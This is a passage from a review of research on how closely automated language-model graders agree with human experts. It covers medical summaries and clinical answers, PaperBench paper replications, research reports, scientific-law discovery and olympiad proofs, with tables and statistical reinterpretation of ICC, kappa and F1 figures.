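| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0 (0 to 2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0 (−2 to 1) |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0 (−2.25 to 1) |

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an ICC of 0.818 and a median difference of 0. The median difference is weak evidence, because Phi 3.5 also had a median difference of 0 but barely agreed with the physicians. The ICC is more informative, but Croxford and colleagues used the consistency version, which is unaffected by a constant gap between two graders. Mixtral and GPT-4o had nearly the same ICC (0.733 and 0.730), even though Mixtral typically scored a point higher than the physicians. Alpha is affected by such a gap, and it was much lower for Mixtral than for GPT-4o (0.429 against 0.574).

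The best grader was also lenient, with scores that mostly equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by a point, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). A panel of three o3-mini agents, one told to score high, one told to score low and one to decide, erred about equally in both directions but had a lower ICC. The physicians gave one summary 3 for organisation, as did a single o3-mini. Both scoring agents in the panel gave it 5, even the one told to score low, so the deciding agent had no disagreement to resolve. The comparison slightly disadvantages the panel, which the team ran only once to save money.

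For comparison, the physicians had an ICC of 0.867 when the group developed PDSQI-9. It is tempting to set 0.818 against 0.867 and conclude that o3-mini falls just short of a physician, but the two figures describe different things. Both use a form of the ICC that gives the reliability of an average, and an average is more reliable than a single set of scores. With two sets, the value for a single one is

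$$\text{ICC}_{\text{single}} = \frac{\text{ICC}_{\text{average}}}{2 - \text{ICC}_{\text{average}}}$$

so 0.818 becomes 0.69. If the physicians' 0.867 is the reliability of the average of all seven, the value for single physicians is only about 0.48. One such physician, compared with the average of the other six, would reach a little over 0.6. On this rough estimate, the median of seven o3-mini runs was at least as close to the panel as a typical physician. When the team replaced each physician in turn with o3-mini, the panel's ICC did not change significantly. That supports the estimate, though only weakly, because swapping one of seven members can't change the reliability of an average by much.

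Models trained to reason at length before answering graded summaries better than other models did, especially on whether a summary cited its sources, was well organised and synthesised the information. One summary for an emergency doctor listed facts without connecting them or putting the urgent problem first. The physicians and o3-mini gave it 2 for synthesis, while GPT-4o gave it 5 for "excellent synthesis".

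Tuning on the physicians' scores raised the ICC of the small Llama model from 0.332 to 0.560 but barely helped Mixtral. To reduce leniency, one training step taught the models to prefer the physicians' median scores over the same scores raised by one point, but Mixtral still scored a point too high.

The team also tested the graders on 31 summaries of patients' active problems, which were made from another hospital's records and scored with a different rubric. The ICC for o3-mini fell to 0.710. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with ten minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician.

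### The MedHELM jury

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury, which combines the scores of several automated graders, for the 13 of its 35 benchmarks that require free text. The team chose three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, because they wanted an odd number and didn't want any single developer's biases to dominate. Each model rated an answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings.

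Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three scales, with at least two clinicians per answer. Thirty-one answers came from ACI-Bench, which tests clinical note writing, and 25 came from MEDIQA, which tests answers to patients. Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, then computed the ICC. They included ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping words, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, for comparison.

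| Answers | Jury | Clinicians with each other | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| ACI-Bench (notes) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| MEDIQA (answers to patients) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

There is only thin evidence for Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury agreed with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with each other. The jury's 95% confidence interval (0.10 to 0.69) contains the clinicians' entire interval (0.30 to 0.59). BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians overall, although few people would replace a clinician with it. On clinical notes, the jury did worse than a count of shared words.

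The comparison also favours the jury, because its score was compared with the clinicians' average, while the clinicians were compared with each other in pairs. By the formula above, an ICC of 0.43 corresponds to about 0.27 between single clinicians. Another equally reliable clinician, compared with the average of two others, would score about 0.50 on the jury's measure, slightly more than the jury's 0.47. The sample is too small to show that any of these figures really differ.

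Both values are low in absolute terms. The jury's 0.47 becomes about 0.31 when converted in the same way, so less than a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Differences in strictness can't explain this because the rescaling removed them.

A more likely cause is that the answers were too similar in quality. Across MedHELM, the nine models averaged between 0.74 and 0.89 out of 1 on both types of task. If nearly all answers are fairly good, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation in scores. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench agree on clearly good or bad replies and disagree on those in between. They cite a similar pattern in pathology, where agreement on breast biopsies was 75% overall but 48% for borderline abnormalities.

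The scales were also general, so each clinician had to decide what a complete answer would contain. Bedi and colleagues suggest that rubrics for individual cases might work better. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models judged only whether particular facts were present in a clinical summary. It reached a kappa of 0.81 against the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Kappa for single facts and the ICC for whole answers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that a narrower question helps. Checking facts still leaves overall quality to be judged, since a summary can contain all the right facts and be hard to use.

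### Eight graders on five clinical tasks

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested whether a grader that works on one clinical task also works on others. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to 5,250 responses, mostly for seven published studies. The responses came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, so they probably vary more in quality than a sample written only by recent models. The comparison of graders covers five tasks:

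- **NEJM conference cases.** The response is a list of possible diagnoses for a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It scores 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and 5 means that the list includes the correct diagnosis.
- **Landmark cases.** The response argues for and against several diagnoses, chooses one and proposes next steps, for up to 19 points.
- **Grey Matters cases.** The response answers several questions about how to manage a patient, and each question has its own rubric.
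- **NEJM Healer cases.** The response is a consultation note, which earns up to 10 points for its summary, its list of diagnoses and its explanations.
- **Emergency cases.** The response is a list of diagnoses for a real patient at a Boston hospital, scored like the NEJM conference cases.

Eight models scored the responses using only the published rubric. Buckley and colleagues counted a model's score as agreeing with the physicians' if it was within one point on the two tasks scored from 0 to 5, and within 10% of the maximum score on the others. The table gives this agreement rate, with weighted kappa in brackets. PrecepTron is a version of Qwen3-32B that the team tuned on physicians' scores.

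| Grader | NEJM conference | Landmark | Grey Matters | NEJM Healer | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% (0.56) | 28% (0.48) | 84% (0.88) | 82% (0.81) | 91% (0.77) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% (0.62) | 68% (0.80) | 80% (0.88) | 78% (0.71) | 86% (0.73) |
| GPT-5 | 87% (0.65) | 30% (0.54) | 71% (0.86) | 75% (0.58) | 87% (0.72) |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% (0.55) | 46% (0.62) | 72% (0.75) | 76% (0.54) | 87% (0.68) |
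| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% (0.62) | 49% (0.43) | 74% (0.83) | 65% (0.47) | 90% (0.65) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87% (0.61) | 55% (0.66) | 17% (0.60) | 69% (0.42) | 89% (0.59) |
| Mistral-3-8B | 53% (0.38) | 54% (0.72) | 62% (0.72) | 63% (0.54) | 75% (0.53) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% (0.32) | 43% (0.38) | 44% (0.62) | 46% (0.12) | 75% (0.45) |
| PrecepTron | 92% (0.71) | 61% (0.80) | 80% (0.78) | 81% (0.80) | 91% (0.60) |
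| Physicians with each other | 92% (0.68) | 67% (0.92) | 95% (0.90) | 77% (0.83) | 88% (0.66) |

Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the physicians' agreement rate on the Healer cases (82% versus 77%) and the emergency cases (91% versus 88%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly exceeded it on the Landmark cases. No untuned model reached the physicians' rate on the NEJM conference or Grey Matters cases, so none matched them on all five tasks. A researcher who validated Claude on the Healer cases, where its agreement was 82%, and then used it on the Landmark cases would have had only 28% agreement.

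Much of that drop occurs because the models gave lower scores overall than physicians did. On the Landmark cases, physicians gave an average of 74% of the points, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. The rule allows a difference of 10 percentage points, so a grader that is 15 points stricter than physicians will usually fail even if it ranks the responses well. The rule is also stricter here than elsewhere. A tolerance of one point out of five is 20% of the scale, but 10% of 19 points allows a difference of only one whole point, or about 5% of the scale.

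A correction for strictness would have to differ by task. Claude was the harshest of the three commercial models on the NEJM conference cases, where it gave an average score of 71% and the physicians gave 88%. It was the most lenient on the emergency cases, where it gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%. Gemini matched the physicians' average on the Landmark cases but was too strict on the conference cases and too generous on the Healer cases. On JHealthBench-L, by contrast, all nine graders were too strict when they marked single criteria.

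Agreement rates and weighted kappa sometimes lead to different conclusions. On the Landmark cases, Gemini's agreement rate was as high as the physicians', but its kappa was clearly lower (0.80 versus 0.92). Two physicians often differed by more than a point on these cases, but their differences were small compared with those between good and bad responses. On the emergency cases, even Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, had a higher agreement rate (89%) than the physicians but a lower kappa.

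The physicians' row also understates how well a physician would do under the graders' test. Buckley and colleagues compared the graders with the score the physicians had agreed on, or with the physicians' average if they hadn't agreed, but compared the physicians with each other. If two physicians give a Healer note 6 and 8 out of 10, they disagree under the 10% rule, but both are within a point of their average, and so is a grader that gives 6, 7 or 8. Claude's five-point lead on the Healer cases could come entirely from such notes.

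### Tuning a grader on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues made PrecepTron with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained one set of weights for each rubric, using responses to between 2 and 46 cases per task, and tested the grader on other cases. This is a stronger test than ClinConsensus's test of its tuned grader, which was probably trained on physicians' marks for the cases used to test it.

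The agreement rate rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain was on the Landmark cases, from 46% to 61%, after training on 93 responses to two cases. PrecepTron reached or exceeded the physicians' rate on three tasks but stayed below it on the Landmark and Grey Matters cases. It did better than the average of the three commercial models on the conference cases (92% against 83%) and the Landmark cases (61% against 44%), and about equally well on the rest. Averaging does little when two of the three graders are much too strict, as they were on the Landmark cases.

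Putting the physicians' scores in the prompt was less reliable than training on them. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%. A program that searches for better prompts lowered agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. Croxford and colleagues had found that examples slightly helped o3-mini and slightly hurt GPT-4o.

Because most scores in the training data were near the top, Buckley and colleagues repeated examples with low and middling scores until the three groups were about equal in size, with a limit of five times the original number. Without this step, agreement on the Healer cases hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the model mostly gave the most common scores. On the emergency cases, tuning lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60 even with this step, although agreement rose from 87% to 91%.

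Some of the results are less certain than they look. The Landmark test covers 185 responses but only four cases, and the Grey Matters test covers three. The confidence intervals treat the responses as independent, so they leave out most of the uncertainty about how the grader would perform on new cases. Results also vary between training runs. The table gives a kappa of 0.80 for PrecepTron on the Healer cases, but the average over three runs was 0.72.

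Buckley and colleagues recommend validating a grader on each new task, regardless of how it performed on other tasks, by collecting 50 to 100 responses of varied quality and having at least two physicians score each one. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used physicians' ratings on 110 published cases to calibrate their grader before it scored 3,040 AI-written second opinions on 190 other cases.

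A grader tuned on physicians' scores learns their scoring habits, including their mistakes. PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human scoring, which shows that it had learned how those panels score but not that they scored correctly. In one later test, the correct diagnosis was a fistula between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5 suggested three other causes of a racing heart and missed the fistula, but PrecepTron gave its answer 5 out of 5. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect lenient scoring by the original physicians.

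The same series of tests raised doubts about the rubrics. The team showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each NEJM conference case and had PrecepTron score its diagnoses. When GPT-5 saw about 40 words or fewer, its list of ten diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases, though its first choice was correct in only 12%. A rubric that gives full marks for the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten rewards good guesses as well as careful reasoning, even when physicians apply it faithfully.

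## Replications of research papers and scientific reports

An attempt to replicate a published study can contain dozens of code files, logs and tables of results, and a human expert can need tens of hours to grade it. For *PaperBench*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and asked them to write code from scratch to reproduce the results. An automated grader checked each attempt against hundreds of small requirements.

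### How PaperBench marks a replication

Each paper has its own rubric, which OpenAI's engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors checked. The rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. This requirement splits into branches for the separate contributions, which split further until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

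The grader marks each leaf 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). A program then works upward, giving each branch the weighted average of the parts below it:

$$S_{\text{branch}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each part is weighted by its importance relative to its neighbours. If a branch has one part with a weight of 2 that scores 50% and another with a weight of 1 that scores 20%, the branch scores 40%. The score at the top of the tree is the submission's replication score.

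There are three types of leaf, and the grader sees different files for each:

- **Code Development** (3,674 leaves). The source code appears to implement something correctly. The grader sees the code but not what happened when it ran.
- **Execution** (4,076 leaves). A particular part of the code ran successfully. The grader sees the code and the log of the run.
- **Result Match** (566 leaves). The output agrees with a finding of the paper. The grader sees the log and the files that the run produced, but not the source code.

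Before grading, OpenAI runs each submission on a fresh machine, which separates real output from numbers the agent typed in by hand. A submission without a script that runs everything fails all the Execution and Result Match criteria.

The grader marks each leaf in a separate request that contains the paper, the author's clarifications, the requirement and the submission's files. If the files are too long for the model to read at once, the grader ranks them by relevance to the requirement and reads only the top ten. It can therefore give a wrong mark because it misjudged the code or because it never read the right file.

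Grading one submission with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. Testing one agent took 60 submissions, three for each paper, which would cost roughly $4,000 to grade with o3-mini or $72,000 with experts.

### JudgeEval

To check the grader, the team built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers. Some replications were new and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. None was an attempt to fool the grader. Experts marked every leaf, and their marks were the reference labels. The table gives each grader's F1 score, averaged over the papers.

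| Grader | All leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |

The team chose o3-mini because it did about as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

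Every model did best on Result Match leaves, where the grader mostly compares numbers in an output file with a statement in the paper. Code Development leaves were harder for nearly all of them. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify code without running it, and on these leaves the grader sees only the code.

Agents earn most of their points on the Code Development leaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on them, compared with 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. The grader's overall F1 of 0.83 therefore overstates how well it grades the work that separates one agent from another. Its F1 of 0.72 on Code Development is the better figure for that. The problem is worse for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark with only Code Development leaves.

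JudgeEval also lacks a human baseline, because Starace and colleagues do not report how often two experts agreed on a leaf. In their chart of cost and accuracy, they treat the human expert as perfect. They write that the grader is less accurate than an expert, which is plausible, but they did not measure an expert's accuracy.

A related task gives some idea of the human accuracy that automated graders might be compared with. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), AI systems turn the idea behind a paper into a research plan, and graders answer yes-or-no questions about the plan. Two annotators independently marked plans for 30 papers and agreed on 88.4% of the questions (kappa 0.77), and a third annotator settled their disagreements. These figures imply that the answers were split about evenly between yes and no. If the two annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about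 94% of the time. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937 against the settled labels, so it was about as good as one annotator. All the automated graders tested were lenient, unlike the strict graders in the Japanese medical study.

If PaperBench's experts were as consistent as the experts who checked plans, and o3-mini matched their labels on 83% of leaves, some of the mismatches would be the experts' mistakes. The grader would then be right on about 88% of leaves, compared with 94% for an expert. But checking a code repository is harder than checking a plan, so PaperBench's experts may well have agreed with each other less often. In that case, the gap between o3-mini and the experts would be smaller.

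### How marking errors distort a score

Errors on single leaves would matter little if they cancelled out in the total, but usually they don't. Let $a$ be the share of truly passing leaves that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of truly failing leaves that it wrongly passes. If a submission truly meets a share $t$ of its leaves, and all leaves have equal weight, its expected score is

$$m = a\,t + b\,(1 - t) = b + (a - b)\,t$$

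Starace and colleagues do not report $a$ and $b$, but o3-mini's accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.83, so a reasonable assumption is that it grades 83% of both kinds of leaf correctly. Then $a$ is 0.83, $b$ is 0.17, and the expected score is $0.17 + 0.66t$. A submission that truly meets 20% of its leaves would score about 30% on average, because the grader would pass 17% of the failed leaves. The expected difference between two submissions' scores would be 66% of the true difference.

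The last column of the table shows a second grader, which also passes 83% of true passes but only 2% of true failures.

| True share of leaves met | Score if the grader passes 17% of failures | Score if it passes 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 43% | 34% |
| 60% | 57% | 51% |
| 100% | 83% | 83% |

An average PaperBench rubric has 416 leaves, enough to reduce the random part of the error to about 2 percentage points for one submission. Adding more leaves would not reduce a systematic error such as the shift from 20% to 30%.

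The grader must have passed far fewer than 17% of failing leaves on PaperBench's real submissions. Otherwise, even a worthless submission would have scored about 17%, whereas o3-mini, working as an agent, averaged 2.6% and GPT-4o 4.1%. The rate was probably lower because weak agents don't attempt most requirements, and a grader rarely passes a requirement when there is no code for it. JudgeEval's partial replications, some of them based on the original papers' code, probably contained many more near misses.

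The grader's error rates therefore depend on the submissions it marks. For the weak agents of early 2025, the last column is more accurate. Better agents will produce more code that looks right but isn't, and the grader may then pass more failures. The ranking of agents would stay the same as long as the error rates were the same for all of them, but the gaps between their scores would look too small. On three of the papers, the best attempts by human PhDs scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. With error rates of 17%, the true scores would be about 37% and 15%, a gap of 22 points instead of 15.

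Other scoring rules magnify grading errors instead of averaging them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission at each stage only if the submission meets every relevant requirement, so one changed mark can reverse the decision. If a stage had 20 requirements and the grader had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one that was met, only about 36% of flawless submissions would pass.

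### Research reports marked by criterion

A more recent model, GPT-5.5, marks replications in *SA-Bench* (2026). For each claim in a paper, it searches the code for evidence and gives one of five scores from 0 to 1. People who checked 200 randomly chosen scores agreed with about 87% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a central mechanism was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25). This result can't be compared fairly with JudgeEval's, because JudgeEval's experts marked the leaves themselves, whereas the SA-Bench checkers started from the grader's score. SA-Bench's result looks slightly better, even with five possible marks instead of two.

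The same weakness is more serious in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which concerns "deep research" systems, AI agents that search for sources and write a long report. Five annotators saw the grader's score and reasoning on 254 criteria, and marked them as reasonable in 97.5% of 1,270 judgments. This is a much easier test for a grader than matching scores that people give independently. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people called three quarters of the verdicts they disagreed with reasonable. If the same were true here, 97.5% would correspond to independent agreement of only about 90%. That would still be high, but *A Tale of Two Graphs* covered just ten reports.

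*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three graders' marks with people's on the same kind of report. When each criterion was either met or not met, the graders' macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. These values were at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement between humans. Macro F1 isn't comparable across benchmarks, so this large gap on the same reports is better evidence than the paper's favourable comparison with HealthBench, whose values were slightly lower.

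When graders could also give a third mark, for partly met criteria, macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. *ResearchRubrics* takes this as confirmation that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But adding a third mark would lower the score even if grading were no less consistent, and this explains much of the fall. If all marks are equally common, random marking gets a macro F1 of 0.50 with two marks and 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the graders' scores fell from roughly a half to a third. Partial credit was harder to mark consistently, but by less than the 20-point drop suggests.

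Some judgements are hard to make even with a narrow criterion. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) tests systems that summarise the research on a topic. When deciding which references were important, its automated grader agreed with the majority of human annotators, all computer science PhD students, only 65.9% of the time.

### Proposed scientific laws

The validation in Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, is one of the more careful ones in this area. Their benchmark asks AI agents to find a formula that explains scientific data, on 118 problems from six disciplines. A program can measure how well a formula fits the data, but three other questions go to an automated grader:

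- **Recall.** When a model writes down a formula from memory, before it sees any data, does it match the published one?
- **Validity.** Does the formula behave as a law in that field should, for instance by never giving a negative mass? The grader can run code to test this.
- **Structure.** When the team has hidden a new law in a simulator, how much of it has the agent recovered, on a five-level scale?

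Five experts independently marked 135 items for each question without seeing the grader's marks or the name of the model. The sample contained equal numbers of items from nine models and was spread evenly over the marks that the grader had given. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement on the sample therefore isn't an estimate of agreement on the whole benchmark.

The table gives the grader's kappa with the majority of the five experts, and the average and range of kappa between pairs of experts. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below.

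| Question | Grader | Grader with majority | Expert with expert | Expert with majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) | 0.87 |
| Validity | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) | 0.93 |
| Structure (weighted kappa) | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) | 0.92 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the graders are about as close to the experts as the experts are to each other, since every grader's kappa falls within the experts' range. On validity, however, kappa is at the very bottom of that range. The comparison also favours the graders, because only they were measured against the majority.

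If the experts' errors are independent, the marks are balanced, and the majority is almost always right, one expert's kappa with the majority is about the square root of the kappa between two experts. By this estimate, a single expert's kappa with the majority would be 0.87 to 0.93, higher than the grader's on all three questions. The graders are good, but probably somewhat worse than one expert.

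Measured agreement on the structure score depends heavily on the statistic used. The grader gave exactly the experts' score on only 66.7% of items, but it was within one level on 98.5%. Weighted kappa hardly penalises one-level differences, which is reasonable for comparing averages over 118 problems but less so for deciding whether a particular agent has fully recovered a law.

### Research quality as a matter of opinion

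Experts agree much less when judging which of two pieces of research is better. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) presents a method for generating unusual research ideas. An automated system turned each idea into experiments and a written report, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the team recruited 50 people online with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and each of the ten pairs received five judgments.

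GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual judgments (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These percentages can be compared fairly because both concern individuals. The experts' agreement was barely above the 50% that coin tosses would produce, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 includes 58%. The data therefore don't establish that GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

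The experts disagreed so often that, based on the published percentages, even a grader that sided with the majority on every pair would have agreed with at most 76% of their judgments. Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 for 224 comparisons. Their own method ranked first, with an average rank percentile of 0.633 against 0.574 for Claude Opus 4.7, but confirming a lead that small would require a better-tested grader.

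Agreement was similar for research proposals in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), where two annotators chose between pairs. Excluding ties, an automated grader made the same choice in 77% of about 60 comparisons on likely citation impact, and another did so in 72% on originality. The margin of error at this sample size is about 11 points either way. Citation impact, unlike originality, can eventually be checked against facts, and agreement with two people's guesses doesn't show whether the grader predicts it correctly.

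When automated graders answer narrower questions about peer reviews, their agreement with experts depends heavily on the question. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reviews, 15 senior researchers re-marked the work of a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on 25 papers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for identifying which aspect of the paper a comment was about, 0.47 for how well the comment was grounded, and 0.33 for novelty.

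*PRISM* attributes the lower values to minor disagreements at the boundary between scores, because most of the grader's marks were within one level of the researchers'. That explanation is reasonable for grounding, where 98% of the marks were within one level. For novelty only 76% were, so about a quarter of the marks were off by at least two levels. The researchers also received arguments already extracted from the reviews, so the check didn't cover extraction errors.

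*PseudoBench* (2026), which measures how readily AI research agents produce convincing reports for pseudoscientific claims, had the highest agreement in this group. Three automated graders and one person scored 100 such reports on 14 criteria, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.92 for GPT-5.4. With only one human annotator, it is impossible to know whether a second person would have agreed as closely. The kappas also combine all 14 criteria, so if nearly every report scores high on some criteria and low on others, a grader can get much of the agreement by learning that pattern, without telling good reports from bad ones.

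### Plans for experiments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) studied how AI agents plan chemistry experiments. An agent has five simulated experiments to find out which of 20 possible mechanisms explains a reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each score several steps of the agent's written reasoning from 0 to 2. The final score is the average of the two models' scores, except that neither model scores its own reasoning.

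Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 samples of reasoning, six from each of ten agents, on two of the steps: designing an experiment that separates the remaining mechanisms and predicting what each mechanism would produce. Kuroki and colleagues averaged the scores for each agent and compared the rankings using Spearman's rho.

| Comparison | Predicting outcomes: rho (95% interval) | Designing the experiment: rho (95% interval) |
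|---|---|---|
| Graders with expert A | 0.86 (0.46 to 0.99) | 0.82 (0.54 to 0.97) |
| Graders with expert B | 0.92 (0.63 to 1.00) | 0.58 (−0.12 to 0.88) |
| Expert A with expert B | 0.94 (0.76 to 1.00) | |

For predictions, the graders ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the experts did, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the graders did as well as a second expert. Each correlation is calculated from ten averages, regardless of how many samples went into those averages. For experiment design, one of the intervals includes zero, so Kuroki and colleagues describe the evidence as less consistent and treat their conclusions as tentative.

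The sample also contained few clear failures. Both graders gave 0 for prediction on only three of the samples used to check this, and they never both gave 0 for design. When both gave a design the full score of 2, each expert agreed in 95% of cases. This is decent evidence that the graders recognise good designs, but there is almost no evidence that they recognise bad ones.

In another experiment in the paper, the team gave nine of the agents more explicit instructions, which told them to spell out what each mechanism predicted. The graders' average scores for prediction rose for all nine, but the agents' success at identifying the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Closer agreement with experts wouldn't solve this problem. The graders had scored what the agents wrote about their experiments,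 without seeing how informative the experiments turned out to be.

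## Mathematical proofs

When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, one of them has usually missed something, because a step either follows from what came before or it doesn't. Physicians who disagree about a reply, by contrast, may both have a reasonable view of how specific the advice should have been. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of proofs by language models, and experts marked each one as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, and a coordinator reviewed their disagreements. Most arose because one marker had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. If an automated grader passes a proof that an expert has failed, the expert can therefore usually settle the matter by pointing to the faulty step.

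The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar competitions mark each proof from 0 to 7, and how much credit an incomplete proof gets is partly a matter of convention. Software can verify proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating ordinary mathematical prose into such a language is still unreliable, as Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Most proofs by language models therefore need a human or automated grader.

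### Inflated scores on olympiad problems

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each problem, for a total of 264 solutions. Four experts marked the solutions, two for each problem. The team then tried three automated graders, giving them the experts' marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The table gives average totals out of 42 for some of the models.

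| Solutions by | Experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

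Petrov and colleagues report that automated graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The highest factor comes from o3-mini's marks for its own solutions (19.5, against 0.9 from the experts), and is partly due to the experts' score being close to zero. The averages are more informative, and they show that both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave about four times as many points as the experts, mostly for wrong or unjustified reasoning.

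These two graders were no better at ranking the models. Across the 11 models, the correlation with the experts' totals was only 0.18 for o3-mini and 0.29 for Claude 3.7. It was 0.65 for o4-mini, but that grader favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI, giving their solutions 41.3% more points than solutions by other models after allowing for the experts' marks. It placed o1-pro above DeepSeek-R1, which the experts had ranked first. The main results don't include how closely the two experts on each problem agreed with each other, so there is no human figure for comparison.

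### Marking proofs as correct or incorrect

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems and provides a human baseline. The 13 experts who marked the proofs had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each expert was right about 95% of the time.

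Dekoninck and colleagues tested automated graders on 292 of the proofs, without reference solutions. GPT-5 matched the experts' verdict on 89.3%, Grok 4 on 88.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.6% and GPT-4.1 on 61.4%. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a grader that rejected every proof would have matched the experts on 64%, more than GPT-4.1 did.

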